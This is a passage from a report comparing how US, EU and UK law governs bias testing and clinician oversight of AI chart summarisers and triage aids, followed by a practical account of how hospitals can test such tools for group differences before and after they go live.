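A language model that reads whole records normally receives the patient's age and sex, so the duty seems to cover both summarisers and triage aids. It applies less clearly to proxy variables. A hospital might conclude that a note about homelessness or frequent visits does not measure race, even if the model's response to it delays care for more Black patients than white patients. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but the hospital has no specific duty to look for such inputs.

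The rule doesn't require a counterfactual test or set a limit on differences between groups. The department can judge whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable by considering its size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer told it about possible discrimination, and whether it has a process for evaluating tools. A small hospital may therefore depend heavily on the information that HTI-5 would stop requiring. Under the rule, hospitals also can't leave bias entirely to developers, whatever the FDA decides about responsibility for devices.

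### State rules on clinician review

Some states regulate how clinicians check AI output. Since September 2025, Texas has allowed health practitioners to use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations based on a patient's record only if they review the records the AI creates. They must also tell patients that they are using AI.

Since January 2025, hospitals and clinics in California that use generative AI to write to patients about their health have had to include a notice that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person. The requirement doesn't apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message, so a hospital that sends AI-written discharge summaries can leave the notice off if a doctor reads and reviews each one.

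## Rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, two laws could apply to the chart summariser and the triage aid. The Medical Device Regulation covers software with a medical purpose, whether or not it uses AI. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, including examining data for bias, but legislators have postponed most of these until at least December 2027. The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act and relies on older device rules, NHS safety standards and equality law.

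### European device rules

Software is a medical device in the EU if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease in individual patients. European guidance excludes software that only stores, transmits or searches records. Unlike American law, the EU regulation has no exemption for software that gives advice whose basis a clinician can review.

Rule 11 of the regulation sorts software into classes, mainly by the harm that a wrong decision could cause. It has separate criteria for software that monitors the body.

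| What the software does | Class |
|---|---|
| Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment that could cause death or irreversible harm | III |
| Informs decisions that could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery | IIb |
| Informs other decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| Anything else | I |

For classes IIa to III, a notified body (an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products) must examine the maker's evidence before sale. For most Class I software, the maker assesses its own product.

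Read literally, Rule 11 would put the triage aid in Class III, because an under-triaged patient can die. But under European guidance, the class also depends on how directly the software determines care, so a tool that guides decisions in a critical situation without making the diagnosis probably belongs in Class IIb. In either class, a notified body must assess the device.

The summariser is harder to classify. It does more than search, because it chooses facts and rewords them, so its status depends mainly on the purpose its maker states. It probably belongs in Class IIa if the maker sells it to help doctors choose treatment, but it may not be a medical device if the maker sells it for drafting paperwork. The same model could omit a woman's diagnosis in either case, and a doctor might still read the paperwork before choosing a treatment.

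The regulation requires clinical evidence covering the patients a device is meant for, and a design that reduces errors in use. It doesn't explicitly require the maker to compare error rates between patient groups.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The device rules can make an AI system high-risk under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo third-party assessment. In *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), the lawyer Nils Lölfing says this means roughly Class IIa devices and above. Class I devices that makers certify themselves are not high-risk by this route.

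Annex III of the Act also lists uses that can make a system high-risk, including emergency patient triage. The triage aid therefore seems to qualify as high-risk both as a device and under Annex III. The Commission's draft, which Eglovitch quotes, indicates that triage systems that meet the conditions for devices are high-risk by the device route.

Before using a system listed in Annex III, a public hospital must assess how the system could affect fundamental rights, including which groups of people it could harm. The Act does not require this assessment for systems that are high-risk only as medical devices. The duties for Annex III systems also start eight months earlier than those for devices.

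Annex III matters most for a triage aid that a hospital builds for itself. Under certain conditions, the device regulation lets hospitals make devices for their own patients without review by a notified body, so such a tool would seem not to count as high-risk under the device route. It would still be high-risk under Annex III, but the hospital would check its own compliance.

### Examining data for bias

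Article 10 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm health or lead to illegal discrimination. The provider must take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be representative enough of the people on whom the system will be used to suit its purpose, and the provider must identify gaps in the data that could prevent compliance.

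A company that trained a triage model on nurses' past decisions, as the Bordeaux researchers did, would therefore have to consider whether those decisions were skewed by sex. The Act emphasises cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, which could include a model that learns from triage levels nurses set with its help.

A model can amplify a small skew in its training data or add a new one, so examining the data is not enough. Other parts of the Act partly address this by requiring the technical documentation to report accuracy for specific groups, where relevant, and to describe how the provider measured potentially discriminatory effects. But the Act does not require a counterfactual test or set a maximum difference between groups, so the notified body would have to judge whether any reported difference was acceptable.

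The duty is also hard to apply to a tool built on another company's language model. The leading developers must publish a summary of their training content, but a list of large sources does not show how they describe homeless patients. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply.

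A hospital can become a provider if it sets up a general-purpose chatbot to triage patients. Under the omnibus, the chatbot's developer must then give the hospital documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing. The developer does not have to do this if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Hospitals should therefore read the chatbot's terms before relying on the developer's help.

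### Permission to use sensitive data

Testing whether a tool works equally well for different ethnic groups requires knowing each patient's ethnicity. European data protection law restricts the use of this information and other sensitive data, such as health records.

Article 10 originally included an exception that let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The omnibus moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. A hospital can now rely on it to test a summariser, even one that is not high-risk. However, the article states that this wider permission creates no obligation to look for bias.

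The tester must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Invented cases are often enough for a counterfactual test of whether a model reacts to the word "Black". They can't show whether Black patients whom the tool rated as less urgent later deteriorated, so a tester studying that question has a stronger case for using real records. The tester must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends. The ban on sharing could complicate tests of a model that runs on another company's servers.

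Permission also helps little where the information doesn't exist. French hospitals, for example, do not normally record patients' race, so they could compare triage errors by sex and age far more easily than by race.

### Human oversight and automation bias

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people who use it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

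The triage aid could meet these requirements with a clear explanation, a button for choosing another level, and a warning about over-reliance, but nurses might still miss its mistakes. In the trial in Pakistan, even trained physicians scored lower when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. Article 14 does not require the provider to measure how often nurses accept wrong suggestions, or whether they accept more of them for women than for men.

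### When a summariser falls outside both laws

Articles 10 and 14 do not apply to a summariser if it is not a device and Annex III does not list its use. A tool that condenses old notes for paperwork could fit this description. The articles also do not apply to a summariser that is a self-certified Class I device, unless Annex III lists its use.

The rules may differ when a public body uses summaries to decide who receives services. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential services, including healthcare. If a local council in the EU used a summariser like the ones Rickman tested to help decide which older people qualify for home care, the provider could argue that the tool only prepares information for a human decision and does not evaluate anyone itself. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks for that reason.

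The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) show how it would apply this exemption to hiring. Software that organises the information in CVs into a searchable database is exempt, while software that scores candidates is not. Tools that display an unaltered employment history may also fall outside the high-risk category. These examples don't settle how the Commission would treat a generated summary of a patient's record, which gives no score but alters the record by leaving things out. If the summary omits a woman's falls but includes a man's, it could affect who gets care as much as a score would.

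### What applies in December 2026

The omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Date it applies | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Already applies | Unchanged |
| Support for staff's AI literacy | Already applies, in a weaker form | February 2025 |
| Permission to use sensitive data for bias checks | Already applies, and now covers more organisations | August 2026 |
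| Duties for systems that are high-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for systems that are high-risk as devices | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

A company selling either tool today therefore doesn't have to comply with Article 10 or 14. Hospitals must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but under the omnibus they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. Some duties for makers of general-purpose models and some rules on labelling AI-generated text also apply, but they do not require tests for bias in patient care.

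The law doesn't make clear which date applies to the triage aid, because the aid is a device and also has a use listed in Annex III. The omnibus requires such a product to follow the assessment procedure for devices, and the Commission's draft supports the same reading. Together they suggest August 2028, but a cautious company would still prepare for December 2027.

If a high-risk system is already on sale before the relevant date, the duties apply only once the company significantly changes its design. Under the omnibus, the company can also keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged triage aid first sold in early 2028, even if its maker never examined the data for bias under Article 10. But companies often update language models, so few tools may stay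 unchanged for long.

### A reform that could change the fit

Legislators are still arguing over whether the AI Act should apply directly to medical devices. The Act divides product laws into two groups, Section A and Section B. Medical devices fall under Section A, so all the high-risk requirements apply to them. Almost none apply directly to products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, because the sector's own law is supposed to contain equivalent rules.

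During negotiations on the omnibus, the European Parliament considered moving devices to Section B. Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose the meaningful duties. MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade body, reports in its *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* that the member states' position prevailed and both laws continue to apply to devices; only machinery moved to Section B.

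The dispute has shifted to the Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the device regulation. The revision would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI. Parliament's health committee has approved an amended version that keeps most of the proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), and the full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). Germany's TÜV association, which represents testing organisations, warned in September against removing devices from the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). Some of its members are notified bodies, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

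Lölfing expects medical AI to remain regulated, probably through AI requirements written into rules under the device regulation. Whether patients lose protection depends on what those rules contain. For machinery, the omnibus requires the Commission to carry over the relevant AI Act requirements by August 2028, and legislators could do the same for devices. A reform that moved devices without copying Article 10 into the device rules would remove the clearest European duty to look for bias in a triage aid.

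A smaller change could come sooner, because the Commission must specify by August 2027 where device makers can skip parts of the AI Act on the grounds that device law already protects patients equally well. Articles 10 and 14 are both eligible. Letting device makers skip Article 10 would be hard to justify at present, since the device regulation doesn't explicitly cover bias between groups.

### British device rules and the safety case

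Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older European rules, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces both. As in the EU, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

NHS England applied this test to AI scribes in guidance published in April 2025. A scribe that only transcribes a visit is unlikely to be a medical device. One that uses generative AI to summarise the visit probably is a device if the summary informs medical decisions. It then needs at least Class I status. The same reasoning seems to cover chart summarisers.

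British policy therefore appears stricter than American policy on summarisers, but Class I status guarantees little, because the maker itself declares that its product complies and registers it with the MHRA. The health technology outlet HTN reports that makers have declared many AI-enabled devices to be Class I. The older rules may also let the maker of a triage aid declare its own compliance if the aid does not directly diagnose patients, whereas the EU would require a notified body to assess it.

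NHS safety standards add a second check, the clinical safety case. Under standard DCB0129, the maker lists the ways its product could harm patients and explains how it controls each risk. Under DCB0160, the organisation that uses the product does the same for its own setting. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, oversees the work under both standards.

One hazard of the summariser would be that it omits a recent fall. The hospital would assess how likely and serious this is, then add a control, such as requiring staff to open the full record before planning care. Because the standards do not require separate figures for different patient groups, the hospital could record a single rate for all patients in the hazard log, which would not show whether the tool omits falls more often for women.

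The safety case can also cover how clinicians react to the model's output, because over-reliance is a hazard. But a claim that staff will check the record is an assumption until someone observes whether they do.

### The AI Airlock and the national commission

In the AI Airlock, the MHRA works with companies and the NHS to test how to regulate difficult AI products. One pilot project, from Philips, used generative AI to write the summary at the end of a radiology report, and a later round included software that writes clinical notes. Taking part is voluntary and does not amount to approval. The trials help the MHRA decide what evidence to ask for.

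The government also set up a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare. Its 2025 announcement, *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, stated that regulatory uncertainty was holding back AI note-taking tools. According to Patient Safety Learning, health professionals who responded to the commission's call for evidence warned that a lack of training could increase automation bias.

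The commission's report, the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), appeared on 10 September. According to HTN, it recommends treating health equity as a critical part of safety and performance, improving how the MHRA classifies devices, and letting products reach the market in stages while evidence accumulates. Taylor (2026), in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI*, writes that the report also recommends that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on human factors, meaning how people use a product.

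*UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations in October. Acceptance doesn't change the law by itself. If the MHRA made equity part of safety, a maker would find it harder to call a summariser safe based on average accuracy alone. The effect would depend on whether the agency requires results for each group and whether anyone outside the company checks them.

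Equality law already gives NHS bodies a reason to ask for such results. Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies in Great Britain must consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes and ages, as well as other protected groups. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had failed in this duty by not taking reasonable steps to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The software's maker had kept its training data confidential, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. The case was not about healthcare, but an NHS hospital that relied entirely on a vendor's assurances would be in a similar position.

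### Comparing the systems

| | Must anyone test for group differences? | Must anyone test the effect on clinicians? | Who checks before use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No fixed test, but hospitals must make reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination | No general requirement | FDA for devices, otherwise the hospital |
| EU, triage aid | Yes, once the high-risk duties apply | Errors in use, but not responses to biased advice | Notified body |
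| EU, summariser outside both laws | No | No | No outside body |
| UK, either tool | No fixed test, but public bodies must consider equality | Only as a hazard in the safety case | The maker if Class I, and the NHS organisation |

The EU will have the strictest rules for the triage aid if the reform of the medical device regulation leaves them in place. British hospitals may face more demands than European ones for a summariser sold for paperwork, because the NHS standards apply to health software whether or not it is a medical device.

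None of these regulatory systems requires a trial comparing the decisions clinicians make with and without the tool for different groups of patients. A company could therefore comply with Articles 10 and 14 of the EU AI Act without knowing whether its triage aid increases or reduces inequality in nurses' decisions.

The World Health Organization's non-binding 2024 guidance on large generative models also recommends that governments require independent audits after a model's large-scale release, and that auditors publish results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. The requirement would cover summarisers as well as triage aids, because it depends on how widely people use a model and not on whether it counts as a device.

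## How hospitals test a tool before and after it goes live

Many summarisers come as features of a record system the hospital already uses, and no regulator reviews them, so the hospital's own testing may be the only check for bias before a tool affects patients. Most US hospitals report some testing of their older predictive models, but nobody appears to have counted how many test their summarisers.

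### How many hospitals test for bias

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed national figures on hospitals that use predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. In the survey, hospitals reported what share of these models they had evaluated on their own data.

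| Type of evaluation | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least a few models, 2024 | Didn't know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% | 79% | 18% |

The better-known figures come from a study led by Paige Nong and publicised by the University of Minnesota. It found that 61% of hospitals tested for accuracy and 44% for bias in 2023, so the figures understate more recent testing.

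Progress has been uneven. In 2024, 62% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system had tested all or most of their models for bias, up from 46% a year earlier. Among independent hospitals, the figure rose only from 30% to 31%. Rural hospitals also tested less than urban ones (50% against 61%). According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, Nong's study found more testing at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that built their own models. The链 second finding is a bad sign for summarisers, because hospitals mostly don't build them. Richwine and colleagues found that 67% of hospitals that used AI to write discharge summaries in 2025 relied solely on their record vendor's tool.

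These figures are a poor guide to how well hospitals tested their tools, because hospitals reported on themselves and could count a single rough comparison as a bias evaluation. A sepsis score is also easier to test than a summary, because a hospital can compare the score with what happened to the patient, while a summary has no single correct version.

Some hospitals adopted generative AI before others that tested their predictive models more thoroughly. Everson and colleagues counted how many of the three types of evaluation each hospital carried out on most of its models. In 2024, 61% of hospitals that did one type already used generative AI within the health record, compared with 40% of those that did all three and 28% of those that did none. Many of the hospitals that did all three planned to start within a year.

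### Features that arrive switched on

When a hospital buys a new product, its staff can demand test results before signing the contract. Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026) argues that summarisers often skip this step because they come with the record system and staff just switch them on. It also reports that the largest vendors have published no systematic tests of errors or of differences between patient groups. Idem Labs sells independent audits, so it benefits if hospitals believe these claims. Vendors may have run tests without publishing them, but hospitals can't rely on results they haven't seen.

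Idem Labs also cites an audit by Ontario's Auditor General of 20 AI scribes approved for the province's doctors. All 20 made errors. Twelve recorded the wrong drug and 17 missed important details about mental health, so approval is a poor substitute for testing. The audit covered software that writes notes from conversations, not chart summarisers, and its totals don't show whether some patients fared worse than others.

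### Fixing the configuration

No single standard prescribes a sequence of tests, so a hospital can save money by starting with the cheapest. Before testing, it should write down the exact set-up: the model's version, the prompt, the settings that control randomness, the parts of the patient record that reach the model, and how the output appears on screen. In the pain audit, the same model recommended high doses far more often in one set-up than in another, so a vendor's results from a different set-up may not apply.

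Input limits can also cause a summary to miss information. The version of Epic's summariser in a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) could process at most 30 notes or 24,000 characters. If a patient's kidney disease appears only in the 31st note, the summary will omit it however good the model is. Patients with long records are most at risk of such omissions.

### Paired cases and reruns

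The hospital can then take several hundred of its own notes, change the patient's sex or race, and compare the outputs. Rerunning the unaltered notes shows how much the outputs vary by chance. This comparison tests whether the model responds to the patient's identity, which a list of settings cannot show. Local notes matter because they contain the staff's own abbreviations and writing habits. For a summariser, the hospital can check the summaries of both versions of each note against a clinician's list of key facts.

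Paired test cases can't reveal an error that affects both versions. Suppose a triage model does not treat nausea and jaw pain as possible signs of a heart attack. It will under-triage both a woman with these symptoms and an otherwise identical man, so the test finds no difference. If more women than men arrive with these symptoms, the model will still harm more women.

### Errors on real cases

To catch that problem, the hospital has to compare error rates among real patients. For triage, it takes past cases that needed an urgent level, according to an expert panel or the patients' outcomes, and counts how many the tool under-triaged in each group. The number of cases it needs in each group is approximately

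n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true under-triage rates in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when the rates are equal, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting the difference when it exists. For rates of 8% and 12%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0736 + 0.1056) / 0.0016 ≈ 880

The hospital therefore needs about 880 urgent cases from each group. Detecting a smaller gap requires many more cases because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Telling 8% from 10% would take about 3,200 per group.

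Small groups are the hardest to test. Suppose a department has 40,000 visits a year, 5% of them by patients from one ethnic group, and a fifth of those are urgent. That gives 400 urgent cases a year, so collecting 880 would take more than two years, by which time the vendor may have replaced the model. Even with unlimited patients from the majority, the hospital would still need about 520 urgent cases from the small group if that group had the 12% rate. With only 100, it could reliably detect a gap only if the small group's rate were about 19% or higher, compared with 8% for everyone else.

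A hospital with 100 cases should still calculate the rates and report the range of gaps that the data allow.

### Live cases with the output hidden

Past records are often more complete than the information available when a patient arrives. A record from last year contains the nurse's finished note, while a tool in live use may have only two typed lines and no temperature. If those lines are shorter for patients who need an interpreter, the tool could be less accurate for them in live use than it was in the test on past records.

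Shadow deployment can catch this because the tool runs on live cases. Staff can't see the tool's suggestions, so the suggestions can't influence the decisions they are compared with. This also means that hospitals can't learn from shadow deployment how staff would respond to a wrong suggestion.

### Clinicians and known errors

A hospital can use a simulation, where mistakes harm nobody, to find out whether nurses correct the tool's errors about women as often as its errors about men. In the simulation, nurses triage invented or past cases with the tool's suggestions, some of which the researchers know to be wrong.

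Suppose, as in an earlier example, that nurses make the wrong decision 80% of the time when the tool is wrong about a woman and 60% of the time when it is wrong about a man. By the same formula, detecting that difference takes about 80 decisions on wrong suggestions about women and 80 on wrong suggestions about men. Twenty nurses would be enough if each judged four wrong suggestions about women and four about men. If one suggestion in ten is wrong, each nurse would have to work through 80 cases. Making errors more common would shorten the exercise but could make the nurses unusually wary. Decisions by the same nurse also tend to be alike, so the test may need more decisions than the formula gives.

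### Monitoring and updates

A simulation that lasts hours can't show whether staff will gradually stop checking a tool they use for years. Monitoring after launch can catch this, as well as changes in the patients, the notes and the model. But once nurses see the tool's suggested triage levels, their agreement with it is no longer good evidence that it is accurate, so reviewers should judge a sample of cases without seeing either the suggestion or the nurse's decision. The hospital can also record how often nurses override suggestions for each patient group.

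After every model update, the hospital can rerun the paired cases, which takes little staff time, and compare the results with the previous version's. If the output has changed noticeably, the hospital should repeat the tests on real cases and the shadow deployment. It can do this only if it knows about the update, so the contract should require the vendor to announce each one.

### The UCLA trial

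UCLA has run one of the few randomised trials of a chart summariser. According to the trial's registration, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, UCLA assigned 284 outpatient clinicians either to use Epic's tool or to work as usual for 90 days, before introducing the tool everywhere. The registration uses the word "physicians" for the participants, but nurse practitioners and physician assistants could also join.

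The trial began in February 2026, and no results appear to have been published. Its main outcome is how demanding clinicians find preparing for a visit. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort, each from 0 to 100, for a total of up to 400. Other outcomes include time spent in the record, professional fulfilment, ease of use and patients' experience of care.

None of the outcomes described in the registration measures errors in the summaries or compares patient groups. The researchers plan to account for the clinicians' sex and age, but not the patients'. The trial could therefore show that the tool makes work easier without showing whether it leaves out more of women's diagnoses than of men's. The researchers could have used this design to help answer that question, for example by comparing how often clinicians in each arm missed an overdue test for men and for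 women.

Auditing the summaries later may also be difficult. The patient's chart does not store them, according to Syfrah (2026), which reproduces the registration. A hospital that wants to check what clinicians saw would have to save its own copies.

### Voluntary standards

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. The guidance recommends that hospitals ask vendors how they tested for bias and in which populations, find out whether anyone has tested the tool on patients like their own, and continue to audit it after launch. It doesn't specify a test or a maximum gap in performance between patient groups, and it qualifies much of this advice with "when possible".

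In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification covering five areas, including reducing risk and bias. It certifies hospitals and health systems, not individual tools (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certification. The certificate is evidence that a hospital has a process for finding bias, but it does not show that the hospital's summariser treats patients equally.

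Other standards are for researchers. TRIPOD-LLM is a checklist for reporting studies of language models, and reviewers can use it to check whether a study addressed fairness. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied it to studies of kidney medicine and found that few addressed fairness. DECIDE-AI covers the first small trials of a decision-support tool in live care. It focuses mainly on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials, according to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. Researchers who follow DECIDE-AI also describe the intended patients and users, which can reveal a mismatch with a hospital's own population but doesn't test the tool for bias.

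STANDING Together's 29 recommendations deal with bias most directly. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets them out. Under these recommendations, people who compile a dataset should document its limitations, including which groups it represents poorly, and people who use it should test how their choices affect performance across groups, especially those with worse health.

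### Cost and missing data

Many hospitals cannot run the full sequence of tests. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, concludes that most lack the infrastructure and trained staff to oversee AI properly. Expert time is likely to be the greatest expense. At three minutes per case, one physician would need 88 hours to judge 1,760 urgent cases, and a panel of three would need 264 hours in total. Small health centres also have little power to make vendors do the work, according to CHAI's slides for CHCANYS, an association of health centres in New York State.

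CHAI offers free templates that small organisations can adapt. In May 2026, it also released governance playbooks for organisations of any size, covering eight areas that include risk assessment and managing outside suppliers (CHAI, 2026). Templates save planning time, but hospitals still have to find reviewers. Sharing results would help more. Twenty hospitals that each had 44 urgent cases from a small patient group could pool 880 cases, provided they all used the same configuration of the tool. Each would still need a smaller local test, because a pooled average can hide a problem at one site.

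Missing demographic data is harder to overcome. Alderman and colleagues note that health datasets record such details poorly, and that data about underserved groups is more likely to be incomplete or wrong. The gaps can also distort a comparison. For example, if staff seldom record the ethnicity of patients who arrive unconscious, the test will exclude some of the sickest patients.

Paired tests avoid this problem because the researchers choose the patient's identity. Hospitals usually know a patient's age and sex, and often whether the patient needs an interpreter, so they can start with those groups. They can ask patients to report their ethnicity voluntarily and state how many did not. Guessing ethnicity from names or addresses would fill the gaps in the records, but wrong guesses would mix the groups and could make a real difference between them look smaller.
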